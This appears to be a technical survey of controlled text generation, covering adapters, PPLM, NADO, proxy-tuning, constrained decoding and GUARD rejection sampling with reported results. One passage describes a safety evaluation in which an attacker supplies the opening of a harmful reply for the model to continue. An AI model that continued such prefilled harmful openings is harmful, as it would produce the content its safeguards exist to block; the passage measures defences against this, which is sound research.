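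The adapter had the highest score on every attribute in the table, and its lead over plain DialoGPT was largest on the attributes where DialoGPT scored lowest. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 201 replies per attribute, which is large enough that chance can't explain gaps such as 19.4% versus 73.1%. Chance could explain why weighted decoding scored below plain DialoGPT on positive tone. The paper's averages seem to contain an error. Plain DialoGPT's average is given as 32.9% over six attributes, but the five scores in the table already add up to more than six times 32.9%.

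Plain DialoGPT failed mainly because of the candidates it generated. Averaged over all six attributes, only 46.5% of its selected replies had the target attribute according to the classifier that selected them, compared with 96.5% for the adapters. In most of plain DialoGPT's failures, presumably none of the ten candidates had the attribute according to that classifier.

Every system re-ranked its replies, so the table gives only a range for the base rate of a single reply. If the chooser had found a negative reply whenever the list contained one, plain DialoGPT's average base rate would be at least 2.1%. If the chooser had done no better than random, the rate would be 19.4%. The same reasoning gives a range of 12% to 73% for the adapter.

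Weighted decoding made the text noticeably less predictable. Its negative reply to the Christmas message explained a word that doesn't exist. In preliminary tests, its replies were often unrelated to the conversation and resembled the classifier's training data. This was an early version of the method that weighted individual words, so the result is weak evidence about later methods such as FUDGE or DExperts.

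PPLM did better, writing "I'm not a fan of LEDs in general. They always seem to fail." But it was harder to steer towards a negative tone than a positive one. With few or small updates, the replies stayed positive even when the target was negative, and with too many they lost fluency. The range of settings that avoided both problems was narrower for negative replies.

People compared the systems in pairs, giving 4,200 judgements. Adapters ranked first on how well replies showed the attribute, followed by PPLM, weighted decoding, plain DialoGPT and human replies. All these differences were statistically significant except the one between weighted decoding and plain DialoGPT. Human replies came last because their writers hadn't been asked to show the attribute. The four systems did not differ significantly in how human their replies seemed, but annotators often chose "both", which makes this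 test less sensitive.

The adapters' main weakness was repetition. Madotto and colleagues read 200 adapter replies and found that negative ones relied heavily on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". Some replies sounded abrupt when the chosen tone did not easily fit the conversation. Business was a harder topic than sport, partly because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", appear in many other conversations.

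The largest practical difference was speed. On one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token and the adapter took 0.123 seconds. At those rates, a 20-token reply takes about 50 minutes with PPLM and 2.5 seconds with the adapter.

The adapters beat PPLM even though they learned only from its replies, possibly because of repeated selection. If the training replies were already the best of ten, a single adapter sample would resemble a selected PPLM reply, and choosing the best of ten adapter samples would add another round of selection. The adapter also avoids PPLM's search at every token, which can fail in a different way each time.

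### Learning the weights from a test: NADO and DiNADO

An adapter needs examples, whereas NADO (Meng et al., 2022) needs only a program or classifier that checks whether a finished text has the attribute. NADO trains a small network to estimate R, the value function called V in the section on weighted decoding, and multiplies the next-token probabilities by the estimates.

The network learns from the base model's samples, so it has trouble with rare attributes. In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trace part of this problem to noise in the training signal. If R is the network's estimate of the probability of success, a success adds −1/R to the slope of the usual loss and a failure adds 1/(1 − R). When the true probability is 0.001 and the estimate is already correct, one sample in 1,000 adds −1,000 and each of the others adds about 1. These cancel on average, but NADO normally draws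 only 32 samples per input. About 97% of such groups contain no success and therefore push the estimate down.

In DiNADO, Lu and colleagues make better use of the samples by counting each distinct text once and weighting it by its exact base probability. Counting appearances would give equal weight to two texts that each appear once in a small sample, even though their probabilities may differ a hundredfold. They tested the change on CommonGen, which requires a model to write a sentence containing several given words. With four samples per input, NADO included 87.0% of the required words and DiNADO included 96.1%, close to the 96.8% that NADO achieved with 32 samples. If none of the samples succeeds, DiNADO still has no successful example to learn from.

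Another problem is that supervised examples can't determine R, because multiplying every R by the same constant leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. A network that starts training on such examples may therefore learn arbitrary values. DiNADO separates R into a scale for the partial text and relative weights for the possible next tokens, so the examples affect only the weights.

The most useful version, DiNADO-Merge, treats a tuned model as the base model with reweighted token probabilities. It trains a copy of the base model with LoRA and computes the relative weights by dividing the copy's probabilities by the original model's. Training adjusts these weights to predict success. Afterwards, the developer can discard the original model and generate with the LoRA version alone, with no extra computation per token.

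The table gives test results for GPT-2 Large on CommonGen. BLEU measures overlap with reference sentences.

| Method | Required words included | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 24.1 |
| NADO with a separate small model | 96.8% | 30.7 |
| DiNADO with a separate small model | 97.9% | 31.4 |
| DiNADO-Merge | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 32.9 |

The last two results are without re-ranking. GeLaTo guides the base model with a hidden Markov model, as TRACE does, and was the only method in the comparison to include every required word. A trained approximation missed about one word in 90. Even ordinary fine-tuning included most of the words, so the test shows how to make a common attribute more reliable but not how to produce a rare one.

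In a test of formal translation from Spanish to English, the average formality score rose from 0.44 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.53 with NADO and 0.59 with DiNADO-Merge using LoRA. BLEU also rose, from 16.8 to 20.8 and 21.4.

### Borrowing the weights from a small model

Tuning a small model changes its next-token probabilities, and the ratio of new to old gives a weight for every token. A program can apply these weights to a larger model. Mitchell and colleagues introduced this as emulated fine-tuning in 2023, and three of the researchers behind DExperts published a similar method, proxy-tuning, in 2024. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, give the rule as

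log q(v | u) = log a_L(v | u) + c · [ log π_S(v | u) − log a_S(v | u) ] + constant

Here a_L is the frozen large model, a_S and π_S are the small model before and after tuning, and c is the control strength. The bracketed term is the small model's offset. All three models must use the same vocabulary, because the program adds their values token by token.

With c = 1, the rule gives exactly the result of tuning the large model if tuning would reweight tokens by the same factors in both models. For a yes-or-no attribute, a token's ideal weight is the factor by which it changes the chance of success when the model continues the text. The offset therefore transfers to the large model if these factors are the same for both models. They are likely to be similar for "dull", which is negative almost whatever follows. They may differ for "How" if the small model usually continues it with a complaint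 and the large one with a compliment.

The offset may also be too weak when the attribute is rarer in the large model than in the small one. Suppose a single word decides the tone, and tuning raises the small model's rate of negative replies from 1% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 99. If the large model starts at 0.01%, the same weights raise its rate to only about 1%. A control strength of 2 would raise it to about 50%, but would also square every error in the small model's weights.

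A small network may also be unable to supply abilities the large model lacks. Lu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large to write CommonGen sentences from examples alone. When a separate 117-million-parameter model reweighted the large model's output, BLEU reached 17.2, about the same as tuning and using that small model alone (17.4). With LoRA inside the large model, BLEU reached 28.9. Flan-T5, which already followed instructions well, needed much less correction. Reweighting its output with a small model lowered its score from 34.5 to 33.8 but slightly increased the share of required words it used.

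Zhou and colleagues avoid the need for a shared vocabulary by using the offset only to choose between pieces of text. In their usual setting, weak-to-strong search keeps four partial replies. The large model continues each in four ways, five tokens at a time. The program then scores all 16 results by

log π_S(text) − log a_S(text)

and keeps the best four. Each score covers the whole partial reply. In theory, if the small model is ideally tuned, this score measures how promising the reply is as well as how good it has been so far.

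The method also works when a company provides only a model's text, not its probabilities. But the large model still has to produce a suitable continuation by chance. If a five-token phrase has a probability of 0.001 at some point, a group of 16 continuations contains it only about 1.6% of the time. Choosing every few tokens still gives the program many more chances than choosing between finished replies.

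Zhou and colleagues tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and good summaries, then used it to guide a search over the outputs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. For reviews, emulated fine-tuning with the best control strength did slightly better than this search. They suggest this is because changing sentiment mostly means changing individual words, such as "hate" to "love". For summaries, which need changes to longer passages, the search was clearly better and came close to tuning the large models directly.

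On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, Zhou and colleagues used existing 7-billion-parameter models as guides. Guidance raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, although the small models won only about 10% of comparisons on their own. A weak model can therefore help a stronger one choose between replies that the weak model couldn't have written. Emulated fine-tuning and best-of-N mostly gave results between those of the weak and strong models. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on tasks with a correct answer or on attributes that the large model rarely produces.

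### Keeping the weights and dropping the base model

Even an ideally tuned model can prefer the worse of two replies if the base model strongly favours it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, show this from the formula for the tilted distribution. For two replies y₁ and y₂,

log[ π(y₁)/π(y₂) ] = log[ a(y₁)/a(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ]/β

Suppose y₁'s reward is 1 higher than y₂'s, β is 0.2, and the base model makes y₂ 1,000 times as likely as y₁. Tuning multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by e⁵, or about 148, so y₂ remains nearly seven times as likely. The reward here is exact, so a better scorer wouldn't help.

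Their remedy is to choose each token by the ratio π/a, the weight w from the identity, and leave out the base probability. Used alone, the ratio would often select strange words, because a tiny increase in a tiny probability can be a large relative change. The program therefore considers only tokens that the tuned model makes at least a tenth as likely as its top choice. If tuning raises a rare word from 0.0001 to 0.02 while the top word has a probability of 0.5, the rare word has a weight of 200, but the program excludes it because 0.02 is below the cutoff of 0.05. The method can strengthen changes that training has begun, but it can't select a word that is still far less likely than the top choice after tuning.

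Berdoz and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train their models with LoRA on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. On UltraFeedback, one of their six datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average reward of 0.98 with ordinary decoding after tuning, 1.27 with a version of emulated fine-tuning and 2.22 with their method. These scores came from a stronger reward model than the one used for selection.

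Forty human raters preferred the new method to ordinary decoding of the tuned model in 58.7% of comparisons. Results were less consistent for the smallest model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen. When it was tuned on one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the new method to ordinary decoding only 44% of the time. The method needs two model calls per token, and it gave mixed results on models trained with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

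The ratio worked best when both models came from the same training run. Berdoz and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's own starting version with separate Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. On another dataset, Skywork, the average reward fell from 19.3 to 13.1 with the 1-billion-parameter model and to 10.9 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The difference between two unrelated models includes much more than the effect of preference training.

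They also used the method to write new preferred replies, then trained the model further on them. After this training, a model that had started with 10% of the preference data came close to one trained on all of it, even with ordinary decoding. As with PPLM and the adapters, training on examples from a slower method allowed faster generation later.

### Gradients that propose unlikely words

Gradients can still help when a developer has no tuned model. In gradient-guided reward optimisation, Lin and Zhang use the gradient of a reward model to propose words that the base model would seldom choose. Like PPLM, the method uses the scorer's gradient, but it inserts a word into the text instead of changing the hidden states directly.

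The program measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Where the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program uses the reward gradient to estimate how each token in the vocabulary would affect the reward. It inserts the token with the best estimated effect and lets the base model continue until the next high-entropy point. It repeats this a few times for each passage and keeps the version with the highest reward.

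The clearest gains came in a safety test in which an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful reply and the model has to continue it. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced harmful replies to 54.0% of requests. Best-of-64 reduced this to 34.3%, and gradient guidance reduced it to 26.2%. If safe replies were equally likely for every request, 64 samples would almost certainly include one. Best-of-64 must therefore have failed because safe replies were much rarer for some requests, or because the reward model chose badly.

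When Lin and Zhang removed the gradients and let the base model propose every passage itself, the rate of harmful replies rose from 26.0% to 38.0%. Choosing the word with the highest estimate also worked better than sampling at random from the estimates. Sampling often inserted incoherent words and lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 95% to 89%.

Gradient guidance helped less where the base model was already often right. It scored 94.3% on ARC-Challenge and 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, 1.5 points more than best-of-64 on each. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy kept rising as it tried more versions of each passage, up to eight, whereas best-of-N's accuracy eventually fell as N increased. It took 367 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64, but it was slower on a test with short replies.

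Safety improved much less with a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model. Harmful replies fell from 67.8% to 59.4%, compared with 65.9% for best-of-64. The gradient can lead to words outside the base model's usual range, but the reward model must still identify useful ones and the base model must continue sensibly from them.

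## Hard guarantees: masking, rejection and trained proposals

The trained models described so far produce the attribute more often, but not every time. For some uses even a rare failure is unacceptable. A program that expects JSON, a text format for structured data, may crash if the language model leaves out one bracket.

### Constraints that a program can check token by token

JSON is an exception to the general limit on steering towards rare outputs, because a program can often tell at once that a token breaks the rules. A JSON object or list has to begin with an opening brace or bracket, so at the first step the program can set the probability of every other token to zero and renormalise. This is called token masking, or locally constrained decoding, and it works however unlikely the permitted tokens are. If braces and brackets together have a probability of one in a million, renormalising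 raises that total to one, and the reply still begins correctly every time.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that commercial services such as OpenAI's API use masking widely. Masking requires a program that can check unfinished text. According to *ChopChop* (2025), existing methods for enforcing syntax handle only context-free languages, those that a grammar of nested parts can describe.

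Masking can still fail if the text has a maximum length. The mask permits each new opening brace, so a model can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens with none closed. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports similar endless repetition, more often with smaller models.

Dang and colleagues prevent this by also counting the remaining tokens. They express the constraint as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which tokens lead from one state to another. Working backwards from the token limit, the program marks the states that can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens. It then masks every token that leads to any other state. On a task requiring JSON function calls of at most 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid output 95.4% of the time, even with 16 texts written in parallel. With the token count, every output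 was valid. Generation took 1.10 times as long as without constraints, and ordinary masking took 1.08 times as long.

### How masking distorts the probabilities of valid texts

Masking guarantees a valid text but can greatly change how often each valid text appears. Suppose a model writes two-word replies and we require the second word to be "dull". The model begins with "Very" 90% of the time and "Rather" 10% of the time. "Dull" follows "Very" with probability 0.01 and "Rather" with probability 0.9.

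| Reply | Base model | Conditioned distribution g | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very nice | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rather nice | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Very dull | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Rather dull | 9.0% | 90.9% | 10% |

The base model makes "Rather dull" ten times as likely as "Very dull", and g keeps that ratio. Masking instead makes "Very dull" the more likely reply. Both first words can lead to a valid reply, so the program masks neither, and "Very" keeps its 90% probability. After "Very", the program forces "dull", even though the base model rarely produces it there.

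Write Zₜ for the total base probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Masking divides by Zₜ at every step, so a valid text y has the probability

m(y) = a(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

The conditioned distribution g instead divides every valid text's probability by the same number, the base rate p. In the example, masking divides the probability of "Very dull" by 0.01 and that of "Rather dull" by 0.9, while g divides both by 0.099. No Zₜ is above 1, so masking never makes a valid text less likely than it was under the base model. *ChopChop* proves a similar result for top-k and nucleus sampling. But a valid text's share of the probability among all valid texts can still fall sharply, as it did for "Rather dull". *AdapTrack* (2025) therefore sets the same standard as g, that the ratio between any two valid texts' probabilities should stay the same as under the base model.

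An exact correction weights each token by the value function V, the chance that the text will end up valid. Masking replaces V with 1 wherever it is above zero, so it treats a 1% chance of a valid ending like a 90% chance. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ban on the word "malaria". The exact correction makes sentences about mosquitoes spreading disease less likely from the start, because many of them would go on to mention malaria. A mask, by contrast, acts only when the model is about to write the word.

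A model can follow a rule at every step and still reach a point where it can't finish the sentence well. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a sentence in which no word may exceed five letters. The model writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then can't continue sensibly because "mortgage" is too long. Backtracking, as in the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, would let it delete the last few words.

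### Why masking does not work for tone or truth

A negative tone doesn't depend on any one token. "That sounds awesome" can continue with "if you hate your neighbours", and "dull" can appear in "never a dull moment". Almost any partial reply could still become negative, so a mask that removed only tokens that make a negative reply impossible would remove almost nothing until the final words. It would then force a complaint onto the end of a cheerful reply. A stricter mask that banned every cheerful word would exclude sarcastic complaints and still allow friendly replies made of neutral words.

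Truthfulness has the same difficulty, since a false opening can become part of a true sentence, such as "The Earth is flat, according to some people". The program would also need to know which statements are true. A classifier can rate the finished text for attributes like these, but masking cannot practically guarantee the rating in advance.

### Why training alone gives no guarantee

Fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid a word, but a softmax always leaves the word some probability. Suppose training lowers a banned word's probability to one in a million at every position. About one in 2,000 replies of 500 tokens would still contain it, so a service that wrote a million such replies would produce about 500 with the banned word.

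Kim and colleagues expect a ban on a word to be especially hard to learn from filtered samples. The model never sees the word it should avoid, so reducing that word's probability substantially would probably take a huge dataset. Teaching a model to include a word should be easier, because every training text contains the word.

### A theorem about conditioned distributions

A mask can supply the missing zeros, but Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, it is impossible in general to build an efficient next-token model that matches g exactly. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

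The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. One condition might be "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Checking a proposed choice is easy, but no known polynomial-time method can decide whether a working choice exists.

Kim and colleagues consider a base model that can write any 3SAT problem followed by any proposed solution. The test accepts a text if the solution is correct. A problem therefore has nonzero probability under g exactly when it has a solution.

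If an efficient next-token model matched g, someone could decide 3SAT in polynomial time by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to a problem's tokens. The product would be above zero exactly when the problem had a solution, so P would equal NP. The result covers transformers, because they compute each next-token distribution in polynomial time.

The theorem proves only that some base model and some test have this property. It doesn't show that a required word or a happy ending is such a case, although Kim and colleagues doubt that an exact next-token model exists even for a single required word. Some cases are easy. If the constraint is a fixed opening, the base model can continue from it. If the base model predicts each token from only the last few, a program can combine it exactly with a finite automaton.

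The theorem also does not rule out close approximations, because the proof depends on the difference between zero and a tiny positive number. It does not show that sampling from g is hard, either. Suppose the base model writes one fixed problem with its correct solution half the time and random pairs otherwise. Drawing until a pair passes would take at most two tries on average and would follow g exactly, even though no efficient next-token model could match g. This is possible because a program that rejects failed texts only has to check each finished pair, not decide whether a problem has a solution.

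### Train a proposal, then reject

GUARD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, therefore combines training with rejection. They first train a model a′, called the proposal, to approximate g. At generation time, the program draws complete texts from a′ until one passes the test. A poor proposal makes the search longer and can distort the result, but every text the program returns still passes.

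Write A for the acceptance rate, the share of the proposal's texts that pass, and g′ for the distribution of the texts that GUARD returns. Rejection removes the failures and scales up the rest, so for every text that passes,

g′(y) = a′(y) / A

Solving for a′(y) and substituting it into the ratio of g to a′ gives

log( g(y)/a′(y) ) = log( g(y)/g′(y) ) − log A

Averaging over texts from g turns the first two terms into KL divergences:

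KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log A

The left side measures how far the proposal is from the ideal. On the right, KL(g ‖ g′) is the distortion that remains after rejection, and −log A measures how much work rejection takes. Neither can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both. A high acceptance rate alone isn't enough, because a proposal that always wrote the same sentence with "amazing" in it would have an acceptance rate of 1 and an enormous distortion.

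The table applies the identity to three ways of guaranteeing the word "amazing" in 30-token texts from Gemma-2B.

| Method | Distortion | −log A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject texts from the original model | 0 | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| Add "amazing" as the last token if it is missing | 6.06 | 0 | 6.06 |
| Train a proposal, then reject | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.51 |

Kim and colleagues tested the forced ending as a simple alternative. It always produces the word on the first attempt, but its distortion is nearly as large as the divergence between g and the original model, because it writes the first 29 tokens exactly as the original model would. Texts that use the word naturally within those tokens stay as rare as before, and nearly all the others end with a word that doesn't fit. With the trained proposal, a typical text from g is only about 1.9 times less likely than it should be.

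### The two experiments

Training with distributional policy gradient raised the share of texts with "amazing" from 0.0023 to 0.416, and the share of stories with happy endings from 0.005 to 0.306 (see the section on fine-tuning). Adding rejection ensures that every returned text has the required attribute, and a happy ending takes 3.3 draws on average instead of 200. A service limited to 20 draws per request would fail on about one request in 47,000 for "amazing" and one in 1,500 for happy endings. With the original Gemma-2B, 95% of requests for "amazing" would fail at the same limit.

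For the story test, Kim and colleagues chose the five openings that a classifier rated least positive, so the results are little evidence of how the method performs on a wide range of prompts. To estimate the distortion, they also needed about a million samples from each original model, which yielded about 2,300 texts with "amazing" and 5,000 with happy endings.

They compared three ways of obtaining the proposal: supervised training on filtered samples, policy gradient and prompting. In the "amazing" test, policy gradient training that began with prompted samples achieved a higher acceptance rate and lower distortion than every version of supervised training, for the same total number of samples. Only the first 10,000 of about 800,000 samples came from prompting.

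Prompting is the easiest way to raise a base rate, and rejecting outputs that lack the attribute then guarantees it, as with a trained proposal. But prompting also made the texts less varied, both for "amazing", as the section on fine-tuning described, and for the stories. The table shows how much the texts in each group overlapped in wording, counting phrases of up to five words, and how similar the stories were in meaning. Lower numbers mean more variety.

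| Source of accepted texts | Overlap, "amazing" | Overlap, stories | Similarity of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned distribution g | 0.032 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Trained proposal | 0.040 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Prompted model | 0.156 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The prompted stories turned cheerful early and abruptly, whereas stories from g and the trained proposal changed more gradually. Prompted texts also tended to be generic. The prompted model placed the required word near the beginning for "restaurant" and "world", as it did for "amazing". Rejection can't fix these problems, because the texts all pass the test. A user who needs a few texts with the word may not mind, but a user who wants to sample the full range of texts the base model might have written with it would get a narrow selection.

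### Sequential Monte Carlo

When a program can check unfinished text, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can keep the guarantee of masking and correct much of the distortion without training the language model. SMC writes several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. At each step it adds a token to every particle and gives each a weight. It then draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to these weights, so it tends to copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights.

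If the tokens come from a masked distribution, the weight at each step is Zₜ, the number that masking divided by. With ten particles in the "dull" example, on average nine begin with "Very" and one with "Rather". At the second step, the "Very" particles have weights of 0.01 each, or 0.09 in total, and the "Rather" particle has a weight of 0.9. Their shares become 9.1% and 90.9%, the same as under g.

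In about 35% of runs, though, all ten particles begin with "Very", and every output is then "Very dull" because resampling can only copy existing particles. SMC approaches g as the number of particles grows, but it may need very many particles if the masked model rarely writes a necessary opening.

Dang and colleagues address this by improving the proposal distribution for each token. As in TRACE, they train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and use it to estimate how likely each token is to lead to valid text. In the example, accurate estimates would make "Rather" the first word 91% of the time.

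On function calling with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy with 16 particles improved modestly, from 69.7% with ordinary masking to 71.6% with the largest hidden Markov model. On 500 questions that required SQL queries, accuracy with eight particles was 67.2% with masking, 69.0% with the token count and 69.1% with the hidden Markov model. Each of these gains amounts to about ten questions and could be due to chance. With one particle, where resampling can't correct anything, the hidden Markov model lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%. It also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on its size.

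### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Masking normally checks every token in the vocabulary at each step, often more than 100,000 tokens. This is fast for a simple grammar but very slow if each check runs a separate program. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of the checks by drawing a token from the base model and testing only that token. If it fails, they remove it and draw again from the rest. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

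Removing failed tokens before redrawing matters most when valid tokens are unlikely. Suppose one invalid token has a probability of 0.9999 and the only valid token has 0.0001. Finding the valid token would take 10,000 draws on average without removal, but at most two with it. The procedure is slower when many invalid tokens are each likelier than all the valid ones together, but it can never reject more tokens than the vocabulary contains. In the paper's pattern-matching test, it typically checked only two or three tokens per step.

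SMC also needs Zₜ, which the program no longer computes exactly. Lipkin and colleagues therefore continue drawing until a second token passes, and estimate

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total base probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and n is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds. After "Very" in the example, the true value is 0.01. The program draws "nice" first 99% of the time, which leads to an estimate of 0.005. Otherwise it draws "dull" first, and the estimate is 0.5 or 1, depending on the second round. The average is exactly 0.01. Individual estimates can be far off, but SMC needs only the average to be right.

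The next table shows accuracy on four tasks for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. The goals in the third row are formal descriptions of how to arrange a set of blocks. "Late filter" is a version of SMC that draws tokens from the unmasked model and removes invalid particles afterwards.

| Task | No constraint | Masked distribution, one text | Ten texts, invalid ones discarded | SMC with late filter, ten particles | SMC with adaptive rejection, five particles |
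|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| Formal goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 47.9% | 52.8% |
| Pattern matching | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 99.0% |

Of the tasks tested, the formal goals are the closest to a rare attribute. Drawing ten complete texts and discarding the invalid ones reached 20.5% and took 4.6 seconds per problem, while SMC with adaptive rejection reached 52.8% and took 2.6 seconds. On SQL, where the model was already right about half the time, the two methods differed by less than one point, and SMC took about twice as long.

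For pattern matching, the masked distribution was nearly perfect without SMC. Lipkin and colleagues could also run full masking on this task, where it took 6.91 seconds per text, compared with 0.13 for adaptive rejection. Adaptive rejection samples from the same distribution as full masking, so it also has the weakness that Dang and colleagues address. Five particles can easily miss an unlikely but necessary opening.

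### Exact sampling that learns from rejected texts

SMC gives no clear sign of when it has used enough particles, as Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. They raise the same objection to Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a sample and is used in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Early samples from either method can be badly distorted. Kim and colleagues tested one such Markov chain and found that it approached g too slowly to be practical.

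Parys and colleagues propose an alternative, CARS, which rejects complete texts but uses information from earlier draws. After each draw, it records every invalid token that could have come next at any point in the text, then subtracts the probability of those continuations from later draws. Suppose the first draw in the "dull" example is "Very nice". Only 1% of the probability after "Very" is usable, so CARS lowers the chance of starting with "Very" from 90% to about 8%. The acceptance rate rises from 9.9% to about 91%. Once CARS has also drawn a text that starts with "Rather", every later draw passes. The accepted texts follow g exactly at every stage.

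Real constraints have far more branches. In tests that generated input files for finding software bugs, CARS still rejected 70% to 95% of draws after 100 samples. A simpler version that recorded only the failures it had drawn rejected more than 99% even after 1,000. CARS is therefore most useful for generating many texts from one prompt. For an attribute such as tone, which a program can judge only once the text is complete, CARS could do little more than avoid repeating whole texts, which helps little because long texts rarely repeat.

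### Locally constrained resampling

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) starts from a complete draft instead of building a text from left to right. For each position, the language model computes the probability of every possible token, given the other tokens in the draft. The method treats the positions as independent, which makes it feasible to sample only combinations that satisfy the constraint. It repeats this for several drafts, weights the results to correct for the approximation, and picks one. Every output satisfies the constraint, and the output distribution approaches g as the number of drafts grows.

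The method, using Llama3-8B, solved all 1,000 Sudoku puzzles in a test where each puzzle had ten missing numbers. GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% without constraints. But the constraint contained all the rules of Sudoku, and a proper puzzle has only one solution. The rules alone therefore determined the answer, so the result shows that the constraint works but doesn't show that the model became better at reasoning.

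### The guarantee covers the test, not the property

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained a small model to find the shortest path across a game map. The constraint guaranteed that every output was a valid path from corner to corner, but only 78.1% were shortest paths, up from 62.0% without the constraint. When Dang and colleagues used the token count and the largest hidden Markov model in their function-calling test, every output had the right format, but more than a quarter called the wrong function or passed the wrong information.

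The gap is wider for a property like toxicity, which no list of words captures. Ahmed and colleagues banned a list of slurs and swear words from Llama3-8B's output and sampled several continuations per prompt. Without the ban, a separate classifier labelled at least one continuation toxic for 14.3% of prompts. Masking the words reduced this to 12.5%, and locally constrained resampling reduced it to 11.0%. Resampling probably did better because it also made sentences that were likely to lead to a banned word less common. Most of the toxicity remained under both methods, although the texts contained none of the banned words.

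Replacing the word list with a classifier still doesn't guarantee the attribute because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a faulty test can let undesirable texts through. The problem is worse when the attribute is rare. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of happy endings and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If 30% of stories end happily, about 98% of the accepted stories do. If only 0.5% end happily, that share falls to 32%.

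Training the proposal towards g would make accepted stories more common but would not improve this share, because g contains the same mixture of real and false successes. A prompt that asks for a happy ending could improve it by making real successes more common among the stories that reach the classifier. The developer would still need people to read a sample of the accepted stories to find out how many have the property.
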